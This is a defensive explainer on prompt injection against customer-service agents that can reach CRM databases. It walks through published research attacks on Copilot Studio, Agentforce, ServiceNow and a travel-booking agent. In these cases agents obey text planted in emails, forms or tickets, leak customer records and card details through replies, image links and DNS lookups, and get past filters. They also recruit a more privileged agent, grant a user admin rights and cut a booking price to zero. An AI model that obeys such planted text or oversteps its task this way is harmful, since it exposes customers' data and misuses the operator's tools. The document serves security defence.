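# Securing customer-service AI agents that answer the public and can reach customer databases

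## How a customer-service agent works, and why a stranger's message can steer it

A customer-service agent is a language model that answers customers' messages and can call tools on a company's systems. A tool is a function such as looking up an order or sending an email. Companies connect these agents to an inbox, a web form or a chat window, and to their customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database of their customers, leads, cases and orders. Salesforce and Microsoft sell kits for building agents, and a company can also write its own around a model from a supplier such as OpenAI. Companies mostly want agents to handle the large volume of routine work. In a Salesforce (2025) guide, a fictional medical-device maker deploying its first agent aims to cut case-handling time by 25%.

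Anyone can send free text to a customer-service agent, whereas most software with access to a customer database either requires a login or accepts only a few fixed kinds of input. The agent receives strangers' messages in the same input as the company's instructions, and a stranger can exploit this to obtain other customers' records or misuse the agent's tools.

### The parts of an agent

A message arrives through a channel (the inbox, form or chat window), and software passes it to a language model. The model takes a stretch of text, called its context window, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Only the text in that window and the model's training affect the reply.

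The operator (the company running the agent) puts instructions into the context window before the customer writes anything. In Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, the operator writes a sentence or two on the agent's role and on the company, then a set of topics, each with a scope and some guidelines in ordinary English. The scope describes what the agent can and cannot do, but the enforceable limits are the permissions of the account the agent works under.

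OpenAI's developer guide breaks a tool call into five steps. The company's software sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools. The model returns the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with. The company's code runs the function, then sends the result back to the model, and the model writes its answer or requests another call. Only the company's code accesses the database, and it can reject the model's request. But the model fills in the arguments, so if one of them is a customer's name, anyone who can steer the model can choose which customer it names.

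The code needs an account to log in to the CRM. For an agent that faces the public, this is typically a service account, which has its own permissions and belongs to the agent rather than to any customer or employee. Salesforce explains that these agents work on channels open to people who have not logged in, so the agent needs its own user record to reach data and perform actions that individual customers cannot. The account that Salesforce's set-up command creates has its own profile and permission sets. Salesforce notes that it has no password, so nobody can log in with it. This protects against stolen logins, but not against a person who gets the agent to use the account on their behalf. The agent can reach any record and perform any action that its credentials allow, regardless of its instructions.

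### One email, from arrival to reply

An invented online shop, used here as an example, has 200,000 customer records and receives 3,000 messages a day. Its agent answers email and chat, and no employee checks the replies. The agent's five tools all use one service account that can read every record.

| Tool | What the model supplies | What the shop's code does |
|---|---|---|
| find_customer | a name, email address or phone number | returns the matching contact record |
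| get_orders | a customer number | returns that customer's orders, addresses and delivery notes |
| update_contact | a customer number and new details | changes the contact details on file |
| issue_refund | an order number and an amount | pays the money back |
| send_email | a recipient, a subject and a text | sends the message from the shop's address |

A customer emails to ask where her parcel is. The shop's software puts her email into the model's context window, below the shop's instructions and the descriptions of the five tools, and runs the model. The model calls find_customer with the sender's address. The software runs the search under the service account and adds her contact record to the window. A second call, to get_orders, adds her order history, including a delivery note she typed at the checkout last spring. The model then calls send_email with her address and two sentences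 about a delay at the courier.

The exchange needed one record out of 200,000, but nothing in the mechanism restricted it to that record. The code would have run the same search on any other name.

Real agents have this layout. In October 2024, Microsoft released a video of one that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool for making agents. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes a simplified replica from the security company Zenity. Every email to a customer-service inbox triggered the replica, which ran without human involvement. It had written instructions, a source listing the representative for each account, a tool for fetching Salesforce records and another for sending email. Outsiders could make it disclose details of its own set-up just by emailing it.

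### Three kinds of deployment

How much harm a hostile message can do depends on what the company has deployed. A bot that only answers questions poses the least risk. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* distinguishes public actions, such as explaining a company policy, from private actions, which read or change a customer's data and require a login. A bot with only public actions can give a wrong or embarrassing answer, but it can't reveal customer records.

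An agent that replies and acts alone, like the shop's, has private actions and no person checking its replies or actions before they take effect. A company can also add tools to this kind of agent one at a time, increasing the risk without ever deciding to. The fictional device maker in Salesforce's guide starts with an agent that answers product questions and looks up and creates cases. The second version can also comment on cases, and the third can also change their status.

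An assistant that only employees talk to is less safe than it looks, because the records it reads include text that strangers wrote, such as case descriptions and web-form entries. The assistant works within the employee's own permissions. Salesforce runs its employee-facing agents in the context of the logged-in user, and Microsoft relies on existing CRM permissions for its Copilot for service teams. Even so, researchers at Noma Security used a sales-enquiry form to get data out of Agentforce, and the employee had only to ask about the enquiry, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recounts. Untrusted input therefore means any text the agent reads that someone outside the company could have written, regardless of when or how they submitted it.

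### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. In the direct form, the attacker puts the text in their own messages to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants the text in material the model will process later, such as a web page or a document. The paper listed email as a means of delivery when email programs with built-in language models were only just appearing.

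The shop is exposed to direct injection through hostile chat messages and to indirect injection through hostile delivery notes. A delivery note enters the model's context window only when get_orders fetches it, perhaps months after somebody wrote it. Email falls between the two because the sender is addressing the agent, but the shop's software may pass the message to the model either as the user's turn or as a document to process.

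Developers train models to follow the user's text as commands and to treat tool results only as information (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). This suits a personal assistant, whose user is its owner, but the user of a shop's customer-service agent is a member of the public. Even a model that followed its training perfectly would give that person's words more authority than the shop might like.

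*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing text that embarrasses its vendor. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection because they think it doesn't affect them. It does affect a company whose agent can read a customer database.

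### Why the model cannot simply keep instructions and data apart

The weakness begins with how software assembles the model's input. In OpenAI's published message format, the user's message, the model's tool call and the tool's result start as separate items, which a function then converts into a single list of tokens. The system message, which contains the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions, goes into the same list. Labels mark which tokens came from the operator, the user or a tool, but the labels are also tokens, and their effect on the model depends on training.

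Ye and colleagues tested how much the labels affect how a model processes text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each label and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models real users' messages labelled as tool results, and the classifier still identified most of that text as user text. The models' internal representations depended far more on how the text sounded than on its label, and injected commands succeeded more often the more strongly they registered as user text. They probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it remains unknown whether larger models distinguish sources better.

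Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar flaw that web developers encountered decades ago. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a field such as a search box. A carelessly written program inserts the fragment into a query, and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a fixed query with placeholders and supplies the customer's text separately as values for them, so the database never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains.

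In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C says he thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar cure. A database handles queries and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so the shop cannot put an email anywhere in the prompt with a guarantee that it will act only as data. Developers can mark untrusted text, train models to prioritise the operator's instructions, or scan for attacks. David C accepts that such measures can make an attack harder, but he thinks they all try to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

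"Possible" seems the right word because the argument is about how current models work, and Ye and colleagues treat a cleaner internal separation as a research problem that somebody might solve. A company deploying an agent now has to plan without that separation.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, meaning a program with authority that acts for someone without it. The name comes from Hardy (1988), whose paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system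 checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, which it did, and the output replaced the billing records.

According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using. The shop's agent is in the same position. When a stranger asks about somebody else's order, the CRM checks the service account's permissions, finds them sufficient and returns the record, without checking whether the stranger has a right to it. A polite message in another customer's name may be enough, without any injection, if nothing else in the system establishes who is writing.

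Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no comparable fix can be made inside them. He says that in the worst case an attacker could do anything that direct access to the tools would allow. In the shop's case, the attacker could read 200,000 records, change the contact details on them, pay out refunds and send mail from the shop's address.

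Hardy's idea can still work outside the model, in the code that runs the tools. David C relays a similar rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an agent can leak private data. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into fetching private data and sending it out.

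The shop's agent has all three through ordinary design choices. find_customer and get_orders supply the private data. The inbox and the chat window supply untrusted content, about 1.1 million messages a year; if one in 10,000 were hostile, the shop would receive one roughly every three days. The agent also has outlets, which are routes by which data can leave through it. send_email accepts any recipient, but an ordinary reply would work just as well, because the attacker is the person the agent is answering. There may be other outlets; Willison mentions calls to other services, images that load from an outside address, and links for a user to click.

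Willison advises removing one of the three, and generally finds the means of sending data out the easiest to remove. This is hard to apply to a customer-service agent, which has to receive strangers' messages and reply to them. The operator can mainly limit the private data, by reducing how many of the 200,000 records the agent can read while it answers one person. Closing outlets other than the reply is still worthwhile, especially for a staff assistant, where the attacker is not part of the conversation and needs another route to get the data out.

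The trifecta also covers only data theft. A message can do harm without any data leaving, by steering the agent into calling issue_refund or changing the email address on someone's account. For this, an attacker needs only untrusted input and one tool that can make changes.

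## Listing who can write to the agent and what it can reach

An operator can work out how exposed an agent is before anyone attacks it. To do this, the operator lists every place where outside text enters, every tool with the records and actions its credentials actually allow, and every way data can leave. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Secure Agentforce Implementation* suggests describing an agent by its role, data, actions, guardrails and channel. Those five headings cover much of the same information, but an operator could fill them all in without recording who wrote the text the agent reads.

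Companies often skip this work. A Microsoft (2026) post on ten common misconfigurations describes a help-desk agent that a support team member connects to a customer database. The builder turns off the login because the agent is "only" shared internally. Microsoft finds more than half of the ten misconfigurations in this simple agent and says security teams rarely get any signal when someone creates one like it.

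### Where outside text enters

The operator lists each piece of text that can enter the context window and who could have written it. An email needs several entries because its subject, body, quoted thread and attachments can each carry instructions.

An email's body can also differ depending on who reads it. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) explains that one email can contain a formatted version and a plain-text version that don't match, so an employee might see an ordinary password request while the agent reads something else. Transparent text has the same effect, as does an image on the sender's server that changes depending on which program requests it. The list should therefore record which version the agent receives.

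Quoted threads are a problem because the sender can type anything in them. In one of Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's examples, the support console displayed quoted lines as earlier messages from the company's staff, so a made-up approval looked real and the agent paid a $4,200 refund. Some help desks also give each case an email address with a predictable number. A stranger can write into other customers' open cases by copying a message to a range of these addresses.

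The rest of the list covers:

- chat messages, and transcripts of phone calls if the agent reads them;
- web forms, including enquiry and complaint forms;
- CRM fields that strangers fill in, such as names, case descriptions and delivery notes;
- knowledge pages, if visitors can add to them;
- responses from other services, such as a courier's status updates.

Even a response from the company's own server can contain text written by a stranger. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an agent that put a customer's offer number into a web address without checking the number. They altered the number so that the agent fetched a file they had uploaded as a profile picture and read it as offer data.

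An agent may also start work without anyone messaging it. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a Copilot Studio agent can run whenever a row appears in a database table, and its default instruction is to use the row's content. If a public form creates those rows, anyone who submits the form starts the agent. Microsoft advises builders to narrow the conditions that activate a trigger. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* recommends listing the exact email addresses that may trigger an agent, which would work for an inbox used by known suppliers but not for one open to the public.

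### Delayed entry, and why "only staff use it" is not enough

In delayed entry, someone stores text in a record and an agent acts on it later, when an employee or another agent opens the record. The non-profit MITRE lists this in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems as *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*. The person who opens the record may not know that it contains instructions.

AppOmni, a security company, tested this in ServiceNow, a system that many companies use for support tickets. Its researcher created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and put instructions in the description of one of that user's tickets. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, the agent called on a second agent with wider powers. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's own ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's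 protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The agents ran with the administrator's permissions rather than the author's, because ServiceNow's agents by default take on the permissions of whoever starts the interaction. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended these behaviours, and updated its documentation. AppOmni ran the test on a set-up it had built itself, so the test does not show how many real companies are exposed, but the settings that let agents recruit each other were on by default.

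The same route is open to people without an account. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the notes to a 2025 conference talk, reports finding hundreds of public forms that create Salesforce cases automatically. In the demonstration, a planted case took effect when a sales representative asked Salesforce's assistant about open cases. ForcedLeak, Noma Security's attack on Agentforce through a sales form, also took effect later, when an employee queried the agent (The Hacker News, 2025). OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found further flaws in Agentforce and Copilot Studio that attackers could exploit through public forms, and that Salesforce and Microsoft issued patches.

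Limiting an assistant to employees still helps, because strangers can't question it directly and read the answers. But if it reads anything that outsiders wrote, it belongs in the inventory with the public chat agent, and it may have wider permissions than that agent.

An email can also carry instructions that the agent acts on later. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an agent that remembered earlier emails. Using a forged sender's name, they first emailed it instructions for handling the next email from a particular online service. They then requested a password reset from that service, and the agent passed on the code when it arrived.

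### How public comments become company knowledge

Many agents look up answers in a knowledge base, a collection of pages that a program periodically copies from the company's website. When a customer asks a question, the software adds the best-matching passages to the context window. If the program copies the whole site, it also copies what visitors have written there.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire posted a comment on a company's forum mentioning a discount code that did not exist. After the next copying run, the agent found the comment when customers asked about discounts and cited it as a source. The staff console displayed the citation in the same way as citations to internal documents.

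Their second method used a profile page. On every run, the copying program fetched the address where websites usually list their pages. The site let users choose that address as a username, so the researchers claimed it and their profile appeared there. The program then stored their biography as company content, including instructions that took effect when a customer typed a particular phrase.

Companies paid more than $50,000 in bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) for the wider research, so some evidently took the findings seriously. The write-up doesn't name the companies in the two knowledge-base cases. It is good evidence that this can happen, but it gives no success rate, so it is poor evidence of how often it does.

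The default settings make the mistake easy. According to Microsoft's documentation, when a builder gives Copilot Studio a web address, the agent uses any public content under it, and a top-level domain includes its subdomains. A shop that enters its main domain could include a customer forum without noticing. Microsoft warns builders that forums lead to irrelevant or inappropriate answers, which a builder could reasonably take as a problem of quality alone. It is safer to enter only the addresses of pages that staff write. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent, lets operators preview every page it has copied, so they can look for comments, reviews and profiles.

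### What each tool's credentials allow

The list of what the agent can reach needs an entry for each tool. Each entry should give the account the tool uses, which records that account can read and which it can change, and which arguments the model chooses. An administrator can check what an account can read by running the broadest query it permits and counting the rows.

The agent may use a different account from the one the operator expects. In Copilot Studio, a tool can run on the credentials of the person who built the agent, so everyone who uses the agent gets that person's access. Microsoft says builders often choose this for convenience during testing and then publish the agent unchanged. Microsoft's documentation describes the builder's credentials as the only option for agents that start on an event, but a Microsoft notice on itelio's site announced a preview for 30 July 2026 in which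 triggers can run on the end user's credentials. This should help with agents used by staff, but members of the public usually have no account in the company's systems for the agent to use.

Forgotten tools also belong on the list. Microsoft warns that people can still call an unused agent if it remains published, and that builders copy connections from one agent to another or leave them active when they are no longer needed. Its post also describes agents with passwords or access keys written into their set-up. Anyone who can view that set-up can read them.

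### Where data can leave

The agent's reply is the most obvious way for data to leave, and it may go to more people than the operator intends. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found agents that answered an email by replying to everyone copied on it. An attacker could pose as a customer, copy their own address on the email, and receive the answer along with the real customer.

Any tool that fetches a web address can also send data out, because the address itself can contain data. In the password-reset case, the agent put the code into a server name and tried to contact that server. The attackers could read the code from the record of the name lookup, even if the server returned nothing.

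Tools that write to records are easy to miss as a way for data to leak. In AppOmni's test, the confidential text never left the company's system, but it ended up in a ticket the attacker could read. Any field a customer can see, such as a case comment or an order note, can leak data in the same way.

### What an outsider can find out

Operators sometimes rely on strangers not knowing that an agent exists. Zenity's *Pwn the Enterprise* reported finding more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Its *Agentic Recon* later reported finding tens of thousands by using a pattern in the agents' web addresses. Part of the address comes from the company's domain, another part is short enough to guess by trial, and the rest is a version of the agent's name.

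The two counts measure different things, as the larger one covers existing agents, including any that require a login. Neither is a count of vulnerable agents, and Zenity says that finding a public agent doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw. Still, one agent that Zenity found gave out a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company. Copilot Studio agents used to be public by default, but Microsoft has since changed the default to require a login.

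Once a stranger has found an agent, they can ask it what it can do. MITRE lists this as an attack technique in *Discover AI Agent Configuration*. Zenity tried it on its replica of McKinsey's customer-service agent. Sharbat recounts that the agent answered one outside email with the names of its knowledge sources and another with a list of its tools and their descriptions. The list included an internal search tool that belonged to Copilot Studio.

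The researchers then used a file name from the first answer to request the file's contents, and a tool name from the second to request CRM records. Zenity reports that Microsoft issued a fix in April 2025 and that those particular messages no longer work. Operators should still assume that attackers can learn tool and file names, and should not rely on keeping them secret.

### The example shop's inventory

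The shop from the previous section has no phone line, enquiry form or knowledge base, so its inventory is short.

| List | Item | What the shop records |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Email: subject, body, quoted thread, attachments | Anyone can write it |
| Outside text | Chat messages | Anyone can write them |
| Outside text | Names, addresses and delivery notes in the CRM | Any past customer could have written them, at any time |
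| Outside text | Courier updates stored with orders | The courier writes them |
| Tools | find_customer | Reads any of 200,000 contact records |
| Tools | get_orders | Reads any customer's orders, addresses and delivery notes |
| Tools | update_contact | Changes the contact details on any record |
| Tools | issue_refund | Pays back any order, with the model supplying the amount |
| Tools | send_email | Sends any text to any address, in the shop's name |
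| Outlets | Email and chat replies | Data goes to whoever wrote in |
| Outlets | Other recipients of send_email | Data goes to any address |
| Outlets | Links and images in replies | Data goes to an outside server if someone clicks or the image loads |
| Outlets | update_contact | A changed email address diverts the customer's later mail |

Any outside text can trigger any tool, because the agent uses one context window and one service account for everything. A delivery note can therefore trigger a refund. The shop has to revise the table whenever it adds a tool, a channel or a field that customers can fill in.

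### How many messages it would take to copy the database

The shop can also use the inventory to estimate roughly how quickly an attacker could copy the whole database. Zenity says its replica could leak about 100 rows of a knowledge file at a time. At that rate, copying the shop's 200,000 records would take 2,000 messages (200,000 ÷ 100). An attacker who spread these over a month would add about 67 a day, or about 2%, to the 3,000 messages the shop normally receives.

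This estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast because it assumes that every message succeeds, that each reply contains records the attacker doesn't already have, and that nobody intervenes. If only one message in ten worked, the attacker would need 20,000 messages. The figure of 100 rows comes from Zenity's claim about knowledge files, but the file in its demonstration had only about ten rows. Zenity obtained "dozens" of records per email from the CRM.

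The shop's find_customer tool returns one record per call, so the model would have to call it repeatedly to get several records. Microsoft advises Copilot Studio builders to chain fewer than 15 actions because longer sequences can become unreliable. The shop's agent may behave differently, but 15 records per message is a plausible middle case.

| Records per message | Messages needed | Equivalent in the shop's normal traffic |
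|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 16 hours |
| 50 | 4,000 | 32 hours |
| 15 | about 13,300 | 4.4 days |
| 1 | 200,000 | 67 days |

A limit of one record per message would make copying the whole database 100 times slower than in Zenity's case, and much easier to notice. The limit has to apply to the whole message, because if it applied to each call, the model could get more records by calling again. An attacker can still collect many records by sending many messages. The limit also doesn't protect a customer from someone who wants that customer's home address, since getting it takes only one record and one message.

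## What has gone wrong: customer records disclosed and tools misused

The worst-case estimate for the shop is based on a demonstration Zenity published in July 2025. By September 2026, security companies had published at least six more attacks on agents that read customers' messages or records. Four of the six extracted customer data from Salesforce or Microsoft systems. In the other two, on ServiceNow and Copilot Studio, the agent also used its tools to change records it should have left alone.

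Researchers carried out all seven attacks, and none of the accounts includes the name of a company that lost data. The researchers all work for companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to make the attacks sound serious. Microsoft and Salesforce have no such reason to confirm a flaw in their own products, so their responses are a useful check on the researchers' claims.

### An email that returned customer records

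Zenity's replica of the McKinsey agent was meant to forward each request to the right account representative, and any incoming email could start it. It used a Salesforce tool to fill in missing details about the customer. The tool could fetch many customers' records, although the agent needed only one at a time.

Once the researchers knew the names of the agent's files and tools, one email got them the whole file of account representatives. A second got them dozens of full customer records, as many as fitted into one message. The agent sent both to the researchers' address, and no employee had to open or click anything. Zenity describes this as extracting the entire CRM, but the demonstration did not show that.

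Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from retests that it was mainly a classifier, a program that scans incoming text and blocks what looks like an attack before the agent reads it.

If that's right, the fix didn't change the agent's design. The agent would still start whenever an email arrived, still have a tool that reads customer records in bulk, and still be able to write to any address. Zenity says other wordings would get past the classifier, which is plausible, but its report doesn't include an example that did.

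The replica does not seem to have been an artificially easy target. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the original also dealt with customers autonomously and searched internal data systems. In *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025), an outside writer who is generally suspicious of security researchers' reports and thinks too many are overhyped still called this one "sobering reading".

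### One enquiry form, three ways out

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts enquiries from a public form straight into the CRM as leads (possible customers). Companies use it on their websites and at trade shows. Three research teams have published attacks on Agentforce that begin with this form, and each got the data out by a different route.

**ForcedLeak (September 2025).** Noma Security's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, says the researchers put their instructions in the form's description field, which holds 42,000 characters, because the name, company and email fields were too short at 40 to 80 characters each.

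The planted text took effect only when an employee asked Agentforce to look at the lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results. Agentforce followed the instructions in the description as well as the employee's. It looked up the email addresses of the company's leads and put them in the web address of an image. When the employee's screen tried to load the image, it sent the email addresses to a server the researchers controlled.

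To prevent this, Salesforce kept a list of the domains from which its pages could load images. One domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The request went through because the domain was still on the list. Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, but didn't report how many addresses left its test system.

Salesforce took back the domain and began blocking Agentforce from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, the company said this protected against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". It did not claim that the change would stop the injection itself. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison calls the case a "classic lethal trifecta" bug.

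This kind of fix also does not remove any instructions that were already planted. Noma advises companies to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions, because those instructions could still take effect through another route.

**PipeLeak (April 2026).** Capsule Security found such a route. As before, a stranger filled in a public lead form and an employee asked the agent to review the lead. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the agent then used a function for retrieving lead information and emailed the results to an outside address. The trusted list from the previous September didn't prevent this because it covered web addresses, and the data left through an email tool the agent had permission to use.

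The agent sent multiple leads in bulk. VentureBeat's report, *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), adds that the employee saw no sign that any data had left. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the tests never reached a limit and that the agent would have gone on to leak the whole CRM. The absence of a limit is worrying, but the claim about the whole CRM is an extrapolation, because neither article gives the number of records Capsule extracted.

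Zenity's newer attack, SalesBleed (September 2026), needed no request from an employee. The planted text took effect when an agent processed the lead during normal business, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. The agent used its Query Records tool to collect company names and deal sizes.

The data left through the server name in a DNS lookup, as the code did in Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's password-reset case. This bypassed the trusted list that Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

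Salesforce responded to ForcedLeak and SalesBleed by closing the route through which data had left, and to PipeLeak by requiring approval before the route could be used. These changes are worthwhile, but the agent still reads text that strangers submit through the form, because it has to do so to handle enquiries. An attacker who finds a fourth route out for the data could use the same form to begin an attack.

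Giving the agents access to less data would have limited the damage in all three cases, however the data got out. Zenity notes that it targeted company names and deal sizes with its planted text but could have targeted anything that Query Records could read. An agent reviewing one enquiry rarely needs the details of every other lead.

### Whether PipeLeak was a flaw or a setting

According to CSO Online, Salesforce accepted that the lead form allowed prompt injection but called how the data got out "configuration-specific". Salesforce argued that the leak depended on the company leaving off an option that requires an employee's approval before the agent sends an email.

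Capsule answered that requiring human approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Paz told VentureBeat that if a person has to approve every operation, the result is "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". Capsule also blamed the default setting, arguing that a system designed to run by itself should not let a stranger's text change its goals.

Paz's objection is weak in the case he was discussing. An employee was already present and had asked for help with a single lead, so confirming the email before it went out would have taken a few seconds. The objection is much stronger for an agent like the shop's. Approving replies to 3,000 messages a day at ten seconds each would take an employee more than eight hours (3,000 × 10 ÷ 3,600), and by the end the employee would probably be approving replies without reading them.

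Capsule has the better case on whether confirmation should be the default. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 the company made confirmation the default for several actions to reduce the risk of prompt injection. The actions it named include resetting a password, cancelling an order and updating a customer's contact details. None of them sends an email, although the notice also says the measure covers all standard Agentforce actions. Salesforce therefore knew eight months before PipeLeak that operators shouldn't have to find this setting for themselves.

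Salesforce later changed the default for email as well. After VentureBeat published its article, a company spokesperson said Salesforce had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that email actions now required confirmation by default, according to Claw Times, a site that summarised the coverage. Most companies run the default configuration, which the vendor chooses, though Salesforce can still say that the old behaviour was a matter of configuration.

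The label also affects who hears about the problem. Vendors usually give a confirmed flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security teams follow. When Capsule published, it said that Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor an advisory for PipeLeak. A company whose security team relies on those notices would have had to learn about the attack from the press.

### A filter that raised an alarm and let the data go

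Capsule published ShareLeak, an attack on Copilot Studio, on the same day as PipeLeak. The company also launched publicly that day with $7 million of funding, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). Capsule sells the kind of remedy its findings suggest, software that checks agents' actions as they run, but Microsoft's response makes the findings easier to trust.

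Capsule targeted an agent that started whenever someone submitted a public form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing company files and lists. Capsule wrote instructions in the form's comments field and made them look like a message from the system. Copilot Studio placed the comment next to the operator's instructions without cleaning it first. The agent then read customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and sent them through Outlook to an outside address. Neither CSO Online nor VentureBeat reported how many records Capsule obtained.

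Two safeguards failed. Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the email still went out. The company's data-loss prevention software, which watches for confidential data leaving, raised no alarm because the agent had used an Outlook action that it was allowed to use. A buyer told that a product "detects" prompt injection should therefore ask whether it stops the tool call or only logs the attempt.

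Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on its own servers on 15 January 2026, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-21520, and the severity score was 7.5. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the entry became public on 22 January, almost three months before Capsule published its account.

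Capsule called Microsoft's decision to assign a CVE for prompt injection to Copilot Studio, an agent-building product, "highly unusual". Microsoft had also assigned one in 2025 for EchoLeak, a prompt injection in its office assistant, but that assistant is a finished product, whereas customers design their own agents in Copilot Studio. Microsoft and Salesforce both received reports of a public form that steered an agent into emailing customer data. Microsoft treated the whole chain as a flaw in its product, even though customers design the agents, while Salesforce attributed part of it to the customer's settings.

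There is evidence that the safety mechanism in place before Microsoft's patch did not stop the attack, but not that the patch itself failed. Claw Times says the patch did not work, and VentureBeat's headline can be read the same way. But VentureBeat's article says that the data got out during Capsule's testing, and it describes no successful attack after the patch.

### Text in a ticket that recruited a second agent

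In AppOmni's ServiceNow test, the agent that read the planted ticket was only assigned to sort tickets into categories, but it recruited another agent that could read, create and update records across a wide range of tables.

AppOmni traces the recruitment to three conditions, all met by default. The underlying model had to support agents discovering one another. The agents had to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put them in one when a company deployed them to the same chat channel. Each agent also had to be discoverable, which it became as soon as someone published it. A background component then searched the team for an agent that suited the task. According to AppOmni, many administrators did not know this component existed.

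The main test exposed a single confidential ticket. In another test, AppOmni used the planted text to get an agent to give the low-privileged user the administrator role. AppOmni also extracted record contents by email where the system could send it. The role change is the most serious result, because the attacker would keep the new permissions after the agent had finished and would no longer need the agent.

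ServiceNow said it intended these behaviours, and Aaron Costello, who ran the tests, largely agreed. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), he called the finding alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. The two sides differ over whether the defaults were acceptable, but they don't seem to dispute what the agents did.

ServiceNow reasonably argues that agents need to hand work to each other and that an administrator's agent should have an administrator's permissions. AppOmni also says the attack succeeds only when tools run without supervision, which is a setting the company controls. Still, the default design did not account for the agent acting on the words of someone who was not an administrator. An administrator who reads a hostile ticket can ignore it, but when an agent reads it on the administrator's behalf, the ticket's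 author may be able to use the administrator's permissions.

An operator can't wait for a patch, because the vendor doesn't think anything is broken. AppOmni recommends running tools that change records or send email only under supervision, and splitting agents into small teams that each do one task. With separate teams, planted text could still steer the first agent, but that agent would have no powerful agent to call on.

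### A travel agent that cut its own price to zero

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test agent that Tenable, another security company, built to let customers book trips and change their bookings by chat. The researchers filled a SharePoint file with made-up customers and card details, and gave the agent restrictive instructions. The agent refused when they first asked it to list its tools, but gave them the full list after they rephrased the question.

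The researchers then simply asked for the details of reservations 23 to 25, and the agent returned all three, with the card details for each. They had given it a tool that fetches one item instead of the tool that fetches several, expecting this to limit each customer to one booking, but the model ran the tool three times.

Nothing in the system checked whether a reservation belonged to the person asking, which was a bigger problem than the number of records involved. Even if each conversation had exposed only one record, it could have been somebody else's. Consecutive reservation numbers made other people's bookings easy to find, but long random numbers would only have made guessing harder. The remedy is for ordinary code to check the person's identity first, then use that identity to look up their bookings.

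The second test used the tool for editing a booking. Tenable had added it to let customers change their dates or the number of guests, but it could write to every field in the record, including the price. A message to the agent changed the price from $1,000 to $0.

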